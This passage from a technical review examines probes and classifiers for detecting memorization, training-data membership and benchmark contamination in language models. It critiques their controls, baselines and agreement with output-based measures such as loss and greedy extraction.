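Work from 2026 tries to separate memorization from general predictability. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the target model with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to the passages in question. For each token, they compute a log-likelihood ratio:

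ω = ln p_target(token) − ln p_reference(token)

Both probabilities are conditional on the preceding tokens. The log ratio equals the reference model's loss minus the target's loss, so it is high when the target predicts a token much better than the reference does. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a memorized phone number. Both models can predict the word "is" after "Alice's phone number", so the log ratio there is near 0. Only the target can predict the digits. If the target gives a digit token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.01, the log ratio is ln 90, or 4.5 nats.

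To test the ratio, Zhang and colleagues used models trained with and without particular canaries to measure how much training on a canary raised the probability of each of its tokens. They then used ratios from a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models to identify the tokens whose probability rose most in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The ratios achieved an AUROC of 0.95, while the larger model's confidence alone scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

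The result depends on the reference model. When Zhang and colleagues tried to separate exposed from unexposed sequences, reference models that hadn't seen the exposed sequences gave an AUROC of 1.00, but a copy of the target model with added noise gave only 0.58. A positive ratio doesn't prove memorization. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, between 47% and 94% of positions had a positive ratio, often a very small one. The target can also do better than the reference because it has learned something general.

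The ratio is itself an output measure. Zhang and colleagues use it to build a probe that can run without the reference model, as part of a method for suppressing memorized text. They collect the activations h at positions where the ratio is positive, together with the gradient g, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the likelihood of the true tokens. They then look for a probe direction u and a second direction v that make the following sum as large as possible:

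sum of (u · h)(g · v) over positions with ω > 0

Fixing the probe's average squared response at the remaining positions keeps it from responding strongly everywhere. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the best directions. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, this one needs no separate labels for each passage, but its training signal still comes from the output.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the probe separated whole memorized sequences from others. With four probe directions, the AUROC was 0.78 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.90 for Llama 3.2-1B, and with eight it rose to 0.81 and 0.93. These figures aren't directly comparable to Slonski's 99.9%, because they measure how well scores rank whole sequences, while Slonski's measures how often a probe agrees with a neuron's label for single tokens.

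They also report Spearman rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.60 for the Qwen model and 0.77 to 0.84 for the Llama model. These correlations show how closely two measures agree in ranking the same items. The paper doesn't name the measure they compared with the probe, but it can't be a simple memorized-or-not label. With an AUROC of 0.93, the correlation with such a label can't exceed about 0.74, which is below the Llama values. They must have used a more finely graded measure, so the probe captured some differences of degree.

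The same paper shows why a good ranking isn't enough for detection. In further tests with a related version of the probe, Zhang and colleagues set its threshold so that about 10% of positions in reference text would exceed it. They then recorded the share of sequences in which the probe passed the threshold at least once during generation. They also tried requiring two or three such positions in a row:

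| Positions in a row | Pythia 2.8B, memorized | Pythia 2.8B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, memorized | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 49.7% | 89.3% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 31.5% | 58.0% | 48.8% |

Triggering the probe whenever a single position passes the threshold should produce many false alarms. If each of 40 generated tokens had an independent 10% chance of passing, 98.5% of ordinary sequences would trigger the probe at least once. Requiring three positions in a row to pass helped considerably on Pythia, where the memorized sequences had also been used to build the probe. On the Qwen model, which the researchers had trained further on mathematics problems, the same requirement barely separated memorized answers from correct answers to new problems.

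#### Reading attention weights

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier's 2026 conference paper *Guess or Recall?* uses attention weights instead of the residual stream. These weights show how much the model draws on each earlier position when it processes a token. For a 64-token passage, each attention component produces a triangular grid of weights. Dentan and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, which are often used to classify images, to recognize patterns in these grids.

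Dentan and colleagues get their labels from greedy extraction on the Pythia models' training data, with 32-token prefixes and suffixes. They divide the extractable passages into two classes. "Guess" contains passages whose ending largely follows from the beginning, for example because they repeat a phrase or count upwards, and "Recall" contains the rest.

Classifiers were tested on Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The main score was F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The lowest F1 for any class was 89.0%. An older scheme with four classes, based partly on how often a passage appeared in the training data, reached 64.7%.

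Merging "Guess" and "Recall" allows a direct comparison with the model's output. In the combined test results of Dentan and colleagues, the classifiers identified about 97% of extractable passages and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. They therefore agreed closely with greedy extraction on natural text, and in larger models than most probing studies use. But the classifiers were given the attention weights for the whole passage, including the ending, so they weren't predicting the output in advance. The non-extractable passages were a random sample, not matched in style to the extractable ones, so the classifiers could have used differences such as those between software code and ordinary prose.

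The distinction between "Guess" and "Recall" is more useful for separating memorization from certainty. The model reproduces both kinds of passage exactly, so greedy extraction gives them the same score, but the classifiers confused the two classes in only about 7% of cases. Attention weights therefore contain information that greedy extraction scores don't capture. Some of that information is the structure of the text, since repeated phrases show up as diagonal lines in the grids, and Dentan and colleagues used such repetition to define "Guess".

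### Agreement that comes from confidence

A probe's score may correlate with the loss only because both follow the model's confidence. If confidence has a correlation of 0.9 with the probe's score and 0.8 with low loss, and the two are otherwise unrelated, they will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each other. A high correlation on ordinary text therefore doesn't show that the probe detects memorization.

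A better test compares passages that the model predicts with similar confidence, some memorized and some merely predictable. Zhang and colleagues ran a small exploratory test on predictable text that the model hadn't been trained on. With thresholds set to catch 90% of true cases, the target model's confidence falsely flagged 16.5% of this text, and the likelihood ratio flagged none. This supports the ratio as a measure of exposure, but they didn't report the same test for the activation probe.

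A probe that only tracks the model's confidence would add little to a filter that blocks recited text, because the model already computes its token probabilities as it writes. In a check for leaked benchmark questions, such a probe would be misleading, because it would also flag questions the model can solve confidently without having memorized them.

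## Control experiments on what the probes detect

As Slonski recognized, a probe can reach high accuracy just by identifying the type of text. It can also rely on topic, date or particular words, because a model's activations carry information about all of these.

The problem is worst with only two texts. The activations at the end of a text depend strongly on its last words, so examples made from the same text form a cluster. A linear probe with hundreds of weights can easily separate two clusters. This is how Rupa and Andy's probes reached an accuracy of 1.000 with one memorized text and one control. They could have reached the same accuracy with two texts that the model had never seen.

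### Testing on a text the probe has not seen

For their leave-one-out protocol, Rupa and Andy start with texts such as software licences, standard lines of Python code and the "lorem ipsum" placeholder, and write two paraphrases of each in the same style. The MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted". Its first paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions", and its second "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". For Pythia-70M, a text counts as memorized if its mean loss is below 2 nats per token. Paraphrases should have a mean loss above 3.

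A single text gives only one activation vector per layer at its last token, so Rupa and Andy place each of 24 neutral passages in front of every text to create variation. At each layer, they train a probe to separate the memorized texts from their first paraphrases, leaving out one pair. They then test the probe on the 24 versions of each text in the left-out pair. They repeat this for every pair and average the accuracies.

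Two further runs show what accuracy to expect without memorization. In one, Rupa and Andy shuffle the training labels, which should bring the accuracy down to about 0.5 unless the procedure itself gives away the answers. In the other, they train the probe to separate the first paraphrases from the second. The model has memorized neither, so an accuracy above 0.5 means that the two sets of paraphrases differ in some other way that carries over from one text to the next. This accuracy reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B. Rupa and Andy subtract it:

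gap = accuracy(memorized vs first paraphrase) − accuracy(first vs second paraphrase)

In the last layer of Pythia-70M, the gap is 0.992 − 0.455 = 0.537. Averaged over all six layers, it is 0.854 − 0.507 = 0.347.

| Model | Parameters | Memorized texts | Mean gap | Largest gap (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 (6) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 (21) |
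| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 (11) |

Recognizing licences doesn't fully explain the gap. The GPT-2 Medium pool contained one piece of code, one piece of web boilerplate and one passage of pseudo-Latin. When Rupa and Andy held out any one of these, the probe had seen no other memorized text of that type, yet at layer 21 it classified every version correctly. It also flagged only 14.9% of 19 unmemorized legal passages as memorized at that layer, while a probe on the input vectors, before the first layer, flagged 93.9% of them.

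### What the subtraction leaves in

The subtraction removes only the kinds of differences that also exist between the two paraphrases, so anything that both paraphrases share and the original lacks stays in the gap. In the MIT example, both paraphrases turn a permission into a refusal. If other pairs follow the same pattern, the probe could learn to recognize refusals, and comparing the two paraphrases wouldn't reveal this because both are refusals.

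Rupa and Andy avoid this problem in a second experiment with only real documents. They took 4,000 documents from the Pile, the public collection on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models, and ranked them by how often Pythia-70M's top prediction for the next token was correct. The top 30 became the memorized texts, and two groups from the bottom of the ranking, matched by source, replaced the paraphrases. The gap peaked at +0.413 in the third layer, where the probe's accuracy was 0.965, and stayed between +0.362 and +0.459 whichever document they left out. Drawing the texts from the Pile confirms that they were in the training data. The result also depends less on individual texts, but it is not much more general, since 28 of the 30 memorized texts came from GitHub.

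Neither experiment separates memorization from the model's confidence. In the Pile experiment, the model's top choice was correct for 98% of tokens in the memorized documents and 35% in the controls, so a measure of confidence would probably separate the two sets too. Subtracting the accuracy for the two control groups doesn't help, because the model predicts both groups badly. The GPT-2 Medium probe flagged code samples that Rupa and Andy had meant as unmemorized controls. Several of these samples had a loss of only 1.12 to 1.41 nats per token, low enough to count as memorized under their threshold, so Rupa and Andy treat the result as a correct detection. A probe that tracked confidence would have flagged those samples as well.

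One result doesn't fit the confidence explanation. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on an artificial string until its loss was below 0.3 nats per token, then applied a probe trained on the naturally memorized texts. The probe did no better than guessing at almost every layer, whereas a probe that responded to low loss alone should have detected the string. The result also means that the probe can miss text the model has learned to reproduce.

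### A gap in an untrained model

A model with random weights has memorized nothing, so its gap should be about zero if the protocol measures only memorization. Rupa and Andy tested Pythia-70M with random weights on seven texts and found a mean gap of +0.188, more than half the trained model's mean gap of +0.323 on the same texts.

A probe can tell memorized texts from their paraphrases even in a random network, because the network still turns different words into different vectors and its attention blocks mix in information from earlier words. If the memorized texts share words that their paraphrases lack, the probe can detect those words. Four of the seven texts were licences, which use many of the same legal phrases.

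Another control suggests that word clues matter in the trained model too. Rupa and Andy built 12 memorized and control continuations that shared an opening and had matching mixes of tokens. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples was 0.59 to 0.73, depending on the layer, which is better than chance but much worse than the 0.99 it had reached in the last layer on ordinary pairs.

Rupa and Andy answer that the gap peaks in different layers in the two models. In the random model, it was largest in the first layer, at +0.327, and fell to −0.042 in the last. In the trained model, it peaked at +0.643 in the fourth layer and was still +0.241 in the last. They conclude that the pattern in the later layers comes from training, and they base their claims on those layers.

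That is a reasonable argument against the idea that the later layers only pass on word clues. However, training also teaches a model to represent refusals, writing style and how predictable a passage is, any of which could produce a gap in the later layers. A better control would be a model with the same training except for the texts in question. Rupa and Andy ran something close to this control on a toy network of about 810,000 parameters. The probe reached 1.000 on a network that had memorized nine strings, but at most 0.661 on one trained on the same openings with endings that kept changing. They report no such comparison for Pythia, GPT-2 or Mistral.

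The small pools also make the results for individual layers unstable. The Pythia-70M pools of eight and seven texts differ only by the line that opens a Python script. Without that line, the gap in the last layer falls from +0.537 to +0.241, while the gap in the fourth layer rises from +0.430 to +0.643. In GPT-2 Medium, the mean gap stayed positive when any one text was left out, but it ranged from +0.095 to +0.250 depending on the text.

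The 24 versions of each text don't solve this, because they aren't independent examples of memorization. Rupa and Andy found that the mean gaps in four Pythia models lie 5 to 8 standard deviations above the shuffled-label result. That doesn't solve it either, because those standard deviations measure variation between layers, not texts.

The licences and boilerplate tested appear on a huge number of web pages, so the models probably saw them many times. The results may also not carry over to text that appeared only once or twice, such as a private email or a page of a novel.

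### Blind baselines for membership probes

Membership probes don't use labels taken from the model's output. The main difficulty is finding members and non-members that are otherwise alike. Developers rarely publish a random set of texts that they kept out of training, so researchers have often collected non-members later, typically from texts written after the model's training data cutoff.

A blind baseline is a classifier that uses only the text, not the model, to predict whether the text was in the training data. It shows how much of a method's accuracy could come from the text alone. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built such classifiers for eight published datasets. On every dataset, the classifier beat the best reported method that used a model.

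The dataset WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published method found 43.2% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. At the same error rate, a rule based on the latest date in each text found 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%. Another dataset consists of old books from Project Gutenberg, and the researchers had matched the publication dates of its members and non-members. But the website had changed the format of its introductory notes, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html", which helped a classifier that used only the text identify members.

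In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found similar clues in other datasets. In one set of book excerpts, the telltale words included pieces of contractions such as "didn" and "wasn". Random splits largely remove the problem. When they tested random samples from the Pile's own training and test sets, their word-count classifier had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, close to guessing.

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests linear probes on the residual stream with two controls. A probe counts as informative only if it beats a blind baseline, a classifier based on word frequencies and surface statistics, and if a probe trained on shuffled labels stays at chance. On WikiMIA-2024-Hard, a newer dataset, the probe AUROC for Qwen2-7B peaked at 0.78 around layer 20, well above the blind baseline.

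Members and non-members in this dataset still come from different periods. A 7-billion-parameter model represents the subject and period of a text much better than word frequencies do, so its probe could beat the baseline without detecting membership. Fitting the same kind of probe to a model trained on neither group would be a stricter test.

Dai and colleagues also tested the open model Tulu 3 on conversations and instructions from two collections, Aya and WildChat. The members were those in its post-training data (the examples used to turn a basic language model into an assistant). The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.57 in the middle layers and 0.55 and 0.61 in the second-to-last layer. One would expect this drop from 0.78 if dates had helped on WikiMIA, but the models and training stages also differ.

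In another test, a score based on the model's output separated members from non-members better than a probe did. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared 32 members with 32 non-members. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across layers before fine-tuning and from 0.30 to 0.55 afterwards, while the output score, which used the loss, reached 0.61. An AUROC of 0.29, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, suggests that 64 texts were too few for a reliable probe.

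Much stronger results come from Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*. Their classifier isn't a linear probe but a random forest, which combines many decision trees. For Pythia 1B, it uses 2,085 measurements of the model's attention, confidence and changes between layers. They report an average AUROC of 0.85, but no blind baseline. Meeus and colleagues, however, tested their word-count classifier on the same datasets. Four of these are from MIMIR, a benchmark that starts from the Pile's random split and removes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data. The ranges in the last two columns cover seven models:

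| Dataset | Word counts only | Loss | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (MIMIR) | 0.52 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.65–0.90 |
| PubMed Central (MIMIR) | 0.51 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Hacker News (MIMIR) | 0.50 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.71–0.85 |
| GitHub (MIMIR) | 0.68 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.67–0.78 |
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.79–0.94 |
| BookMIA | 0.94 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.91–0.99 |

The high scores on WikiMIA and BookMIA are weak evidence that the probes detect membership, since word counts alone do about as well or better. Differences in the text could also explain most of the GitHub result. The evidence for membership comes mainly from the first three rows, where neither word counts nor the loss separates the two groups. MIMIR also includes altered versions of its texts, in which about 15% of the words were masked and the language model BERT filled in new ones. For Pythia 1B on Wikipedia,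 Makhija and colleagues' classifier labeled only 14.6% of the altered members as members, so it responds to more than topic. But a word-count classifier can miss subtler differences in the text, and results this far above the output scores need to be compared with a stronger blind baseline on the same samples.

Stricter filtering doesn't necessarily help. Makhija and colleagues got higher scores on GitHub, up to 0.85, when they allowed less overlap between non-members and the training data, which they attribute to a clearer boundary between seen and unseen text. But under a similarly strict filter, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier reached 0.86, because the few non-members left after filtering tend to be unusual.

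### Why membership may say little about reproduction

Even a membership probe that passes every control might not predict what the model writes, because a text can be in the training data and barely affect the output. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) defines memorization as the causal effect of including a text in training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues measured this effect directly in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, whose data and training order are public, and replaced a small part of the data with new documents. They chose at random which document to include from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared the retrained model with the original, which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

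Among the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents included in training only once, inclusion lowered the loss by an average of 0.022 nats per token. Over 50 tokens, that is 1.1 nats, which makes the exact text about three times as likely. If the loss was 2.5 nats per token beforehand, the probability of generating the passage rises from about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁴, which is still too low for any practical number of attempts to produce it.

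The effect was hard to detect even with the ideal comparison model. The difference in loss between the two models had an AUROC of 0.767, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members caught only 3.8% of members. A text's topic could also be mistaken for membership. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became more likely by 0.042 nats per token, apparently because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. That is more than the 0.023 nats that a paper gained from its own inclusion.

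A high membership score doesn't mean that a text is easy to extract. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), an earlier version of their study of more than 4,000 models, Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were in it. The easiest one to extract had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of obtaining it.

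These studies scored membership from the model's output, and a probe could detect traces that such scores miss. That would make the probe a better membership test, but not necessarily a better predictor of what the model outputs. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) compared ways of identifying training data among candidate texts that a model had generated. Complex membership scores were only slightly better than ranking the candidates by likelihood. They were more useful for rejecting false matches afterwards.

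Repetition can make membership in the training data a better predictor of reproduction. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers up to 32 times, the effect on the loss grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At 32 copies, the loss would fall by about 0.7 nats per token, enough to make a 50-token passage roughly 10¹⁶ times as likely. A passage that started at 2.5 nats per token would still be too unlikely to extract, but one that the model already predicted fairly well could become extractable. A membership probe may therefore seem to predict reproduction on licences and other widely copied texts, but fail on documents that the model saw only once.

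## Altered prompts with the probe and the output measured together

When researchers change only the text around a passage, the passage's topic, date and wording can't explain a change in the probe's score. These tests therefore avoid some of the problems that make agreement between the probe and the output hard to interpret on ordinary text. The fullest results come from a single small model, Pythia 1B.

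Slonski changed memorized and unmemorized speeches in various ways and recorded the probe's mean score at several of the model's 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. The scores run from 0 (not memorized) to 100 (memorized). They cover the first 20 tokens that Slonski considered reliable. In the memorized speeches, the model knew these tokens almost word for word. Slonski also gives the mean loss for most changes to the memorized speeches.

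### Making an unmemorized speech look memorized

The first set of changes was an attempt to cause false alarms. Slonski placed a short label, or several other speeches, before a speech that the model hadn't memorized:

| Text placed before the speech | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a sample" | 46.4 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
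| "Here is a text" | 63.8 | 30.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a random text" | 56.2 | 15.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a very famous speech" | 67.6 | 53.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| "Here is a text from a famous book" | 71.4 | 57.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five unmemorized speeches | 44.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

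The labels mislead the probe mostly at early layers. At layer 5, the average score for an unmemorized speech is above 50 if the prompt attributes it to the Bible or a famous book, but by layer 15 this effect has almost disappeared.

Five memorized speeches had a much larger effect, raising the score from 0.2 to 52.0 at layer 9 and from 0.0 to 25.1 at layer 15. Five unmemorized speeches left it near 0, so prompt length and genre don't explain the rise. Slonski reports that the model's predictions stayed largely unchanged even with the memorized speeches, but gives no loss figure, so the size of any change in the output is unknown.

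The model has no stored continuation of these speeches to recite, so it would make sense for its predictions to stay the same. The activations may instead reflect that a speech following five famous ones is likely to be famous too. The high scores typically dropped to 0 after the first 20 tokens, which fits this explanation, because by then the wording shows that the speech is unfamiliar.

A filter that relied on the probe could still raise a false alarm at the start of a new text. This could also happen in benchmark tests, where testers often place several solved examples before each question. If the model has memorized the examples, the probe might briefly flag a question the model has never seen.

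### Disturbing a memorized speech

The second set of changes was meant to make memorized speeches look unmemorized. The last column below converts the mean loss into a typical probability for the correct token:

| Change | Probe score, layer 15 | Loss (nats) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 0.15 | 86% |
| "Here is a random text" placed first | 98.6 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Wrong source named first | 98.9 | 0.14 | 87% |
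| Five unmemorized speeches placed first | 99.5 | 0.17 | 84% |
| Speech moved to the middle of a random book | 89.9 | 0.66 | 52% |
| Five rewrites with synonyms placed first | 47.2 | 0.92 | 40% |
| The same, with the speech itself rewritten too | 4.2 | 1.26 | 28% |

Labels, wrong sources and unmemorized speeches changed almost nothing. Rupa and Andy found that their probe for GPT-2 Medium was similarly stable. When they resampled the neutral passages placed before each text, the mean gap stayed between about 0.18 and 0.20. This result concerns the probe, not the output.

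Moving a speech to the middle of a book lowered the probe's score by less than 9 points but more than quadrupled the language model's loss. At these mean losses, the probability of sampling an exact copy of 20 consecutive tokens would drop from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 540,000. A probe with a cutoff of 50 would usually still classify the speech as memorized.

The averages could hide closer agreement between the probe and the output. If a few speeches lost their probe score entirely and the rest kept theirs, about 9% of the speeches would have to drop to 0 to bring the average down to 89.9. To account for the whole rise in loss, those same speeches would need a loss of about 5.9 nats per token, or a typical probability of 0.3% for the correct token. That loss is very high for plain English prose, so at least part of the extra loss probably fell on speeches that the probe still scored highly.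 Scores for individual speeches would show whether it did, and whether the change mainly affected borderline cases, as Satvaty and colleagues found when they added context to extraction prompts.

Putting five synonym rewrites in front of the speech halved the probe's score and lowered the typical probability of the correct token from 86% to 40%, even though the speech kept its original wording.

For the last row, Slonski also rewrote the speech, so the loss covers different words from those the model memorized. The loss was 1.26 nats, compared with 1.7 for unmemorized speeches given the same treatment. Slonski takes the 0.44-nat difference as a sign that some memorization survives the rewriting. If so, the output still contains a trace that the probe, at 4.2, barely detects. But the famous speeches may simply be easier to predict, or their rewrites may have resembled one another more closely.

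### What the correlation shows

Across the seven conditions in the table, the probe's score and the loss have a correlation of about −0.94, which looks like excellent agreement. The usual (Pearson) correlation compares how far each pair of values lies from the averages:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

x is the probe's score, which averages 76.7, and y is the loss, which averages 0.493 nats. The numerator is −96.2 and the denominator is 102.2, so the correlation is −0.94. It is negative because the loss tends to be lower when the score is higher.

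The speech that Slonski rewrote accounts for −55.6 of the sum of −96.2, more than half. Without that row, the correlation is −0.89. Four of the other rows are almost identical, with scores between 98.6 and 99.5 and losses between 0.14 and 0.17. The correlation within those four has the wrong sign, at +0.75, but the differences are too small to mean anything. The overall correlation therefore depends on the three conditions that had a real effect.

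The relationship between the probe's score and the loss also differed across those three changes. Moving the speech into a book lowered the score by about 17 points for each nat of added loss, the five rewrites by about 67, and rewriting the speech as well by about 85. A user who knew only the probe's score therefore couldn't reliably work out the loss.

The correlation also describes averages over conditions, so it would be just as high if the probe ranked the speeches within each condition at random. It leaves out the prompt changes for which Slonski reports no loss, which include the clearest disagreements between the probe and the output.

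### Competition with repetition

Slonski's second probe, the one for repeated text, also picks up inexact repetition, such as a blog post's title that reappears with hyphens in a web address. Comparing the two probes shows what happened when rewrites or exact copies preceded a memorized speech:

| Text placed first | Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
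| Nothing | Memorization | 64.2 | 79.9 | 82.6 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Nothing | Repetition | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Five synonym rewrites | Memorization | 61.3 | 32.8 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Five synonym rewrites | Repetition | 21.5 | 62.4 | 86.8 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
| Five exact copies | Memorization | 60.4 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 | 40.8 |
| Five exact copies | Repetition | 4.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

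On the rewritten prompts, one score rises as the other falls. Slonski describes this as a tug-of-war in which the model tends toward repetition. On this account, the loss rises because the rewrites make the model less likely to reproduce a text it otherwise could. Slonski isn't certain that the two mechanisms compete.

A model can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found separate attention heads for copying individual tokens and for copying whole words by meaning. When the heads for individual tokens were disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Five synonym rewrites could therefore make other synonyms more likely at each position and leave less probability for the original word. Feucht and colleagues studied copying from the prompt, not recitation, so this is only a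 possible explanation for Slonski's result.

Exact copies lowered the memorization score even further, to 40.8. Slonski gives no loss for this case, but the model could predict the speech by copying it, and in another experiment its loss on repeated text was nearly zero. The output was probably at least as accurate as before, even though the score fell by 58 points. Rewrites and exact copies both gave memorization scores between 40 and 50, but the loss was 0.92 nats after rewrites and probably almost zero after exact copies.

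The memorization probe's training labels may explain part of this drop, because Slonski counted repeated text as unmemorized when choosing the neuron used to label the training data. A probe that learned those labels well should score repeated text low whether or not two mechanisms compete inside the model. The table also doesn't show a simple trade-off between the memorization and repetition scores. With exact copies, the memorization score rises from 9.6 at layer 3 to 40.8 at layer 15 while the repetition score stays at 100, although a score at its maximum can hide changes in the underlying activations.

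The lower score is reasonable if the probe is meant to detect whether the model is reciting from memory at that moment, since the speech is already in the prompt. But if the probe is meant to detect whether the model could recite the speech from memory, the score is misleading, because removing the copies would make the model recite it from memory again.

### Full stops between words

Slonski also inserted a full stop or a line break between each word and the next, so that a sentence began "I . have . the . best". Full stops made the model's predictions much worse, although it still predicted memorized speeches better than unmemorized ones. In one example, the model gave "blood" a probability of 100% after "tears and". With a full stop after "and", it gave "blood" and "sweat" 50% each, which raises the loss on "blood" from 0 to 0.69 nats.

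Slonski reports the probe's results only in a graph. The main text says that the insertions don't significantly affect the identification of memorization, while the caption says that detection is "really affected" but still works. The safest reading is that the probe kept detecting memorization while the model's predictions got much worse.

When Slonski inserted a full stop only after every tenth word, the model predicted nearly every word correctly except those right after a full stop. Slonski suggests that the model retrieves each memorized word mainly through the word just before it, and that a full stop breaks this link.

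The full stop also changes the position from which the model predicts the next word. In the original text, the model predicts "blood" from the activations at "and". In the altered text, it predicts a full stop from the activations at "and", then predicts "blood" from the activations at the full stop. A high probe score on the words could therefore mean that the activations there still mark the passage as familiar, while the model has to predict the next memorized word from a full stop, where recall has partly failed. Separate results for the words and the full stops would show whether the probe and the output still disagree at the same position.

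### Sorting the cases

The table below orders these results. When the probe and the output clearly diverge, the evidence for at least one of them is usually a description rather than a number.

| Pattern | Change | Probe score, layer 15 | Output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | Label, wrong source or five unmemorized speeches before a memorized one | 98.6 to between 98.6 and 99.5 | Loss from 0.15 to between 0.14 and 0.17 | Numbers for both |
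| Both move | Five synonym rewrites | 98.6 to 47.2 | Loss from 0.15 to 0.92 | Numbers for both |
| Both move | Synonym rewrites, with the speech rewritten too | 98.6 to 4.2 | Loss from 0.15 to 1.26 | Numbers for both, but on different words |
| Output moves, probe moves little | Speech in the middle of a book | 98.6 to 89.9 | Loss from 0.15 to 0.66 | Numbers for both |
| Output moves, probe moves less | Full stops between words | Still detects memorization | Much worse predictions | Graphs and conflicting descriptions |
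| Probe moves, output does not | Five memorized speeches before an unmemorized one | 0.0 to 25.1 | Largely unchanged | Number for the probe, description of the output |
| Probe moves, output probably does not | Five exact copies | 98.6 to 40.8 | Probably a loss near zero | Number for the probe, inference about the output |

These disagreements count against the probe as a predictor of the output, but they also make it less likely that the probe only tracks the model's confidence. Exact copies should make the model more confident, but the memorization score fell. Full stops made the model less confident, but the probe still detected memorization.

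All of these results come from testing a model with a billion parameters on speeches. Slonski also doesn't say how many speeches each average covers or how much they varied.

### Reworded and translated maths problems

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how such signals respond when the wording of the text changes. It tests a detector on four larger open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The detector, called MemLens in an earlier version of the paper, is meant to detect contamination, which is the presence of benchmark problems in the training data.

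The method reads the residual stream at the position where the answer begins. At each layer, He and colleagues multiply it by the model's unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and keep only the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9. They record these ten probabilities, the largest of them, and the entropy:

H = −Σ p(d) ln p(d)

The entropy is 2.30 if all ten digits are equally likely and 0 if one digit has all the probability. These 12 values and the change in each since the previous layer make 24 values per layer. A small neural network uses them to classify the problem. On contaminated problems, the digit probabilities tended to settle on an answer in earlier layers.

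For the contaminated set, He and colleagues chose older competition and textbook-style problems that the model could complete exactly when given part of the text. The clean problems came from other benchmarks. They then used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase the problems, make small edits and translate them into French. The table shows the share of contaminated problems that each of three methods flagged in Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, so it is an output measure, as is exact completion.

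| Method | Original | Rephrased | Small edits | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer detector | 95.6% | 63.1% | 60.1% | 20.0% |
| Exact completion | 100.0% | 16.7% | 15.8% | 12.2% |
| Perplexity | 87.6% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 10.8% |

The 100% for exact completion is automatic because He and colleagues used exact completion to choose the contaminated problems. After rewording, the detector still found far more of these problems than either output measure, but it missed over a third. Translation affected the detector even more in this model. In the other three models, the detector flagged 46% to 78% of the translated problems.

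Rephrasing and translating the problems affected the detector's ranking less than its yes-or-no classifications. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.94 with rephrasing and to 0.84 with translation. Most translated problems from the contaminated set still scored above most clean ones, but 80% of the translated problems fell below the cutoff.

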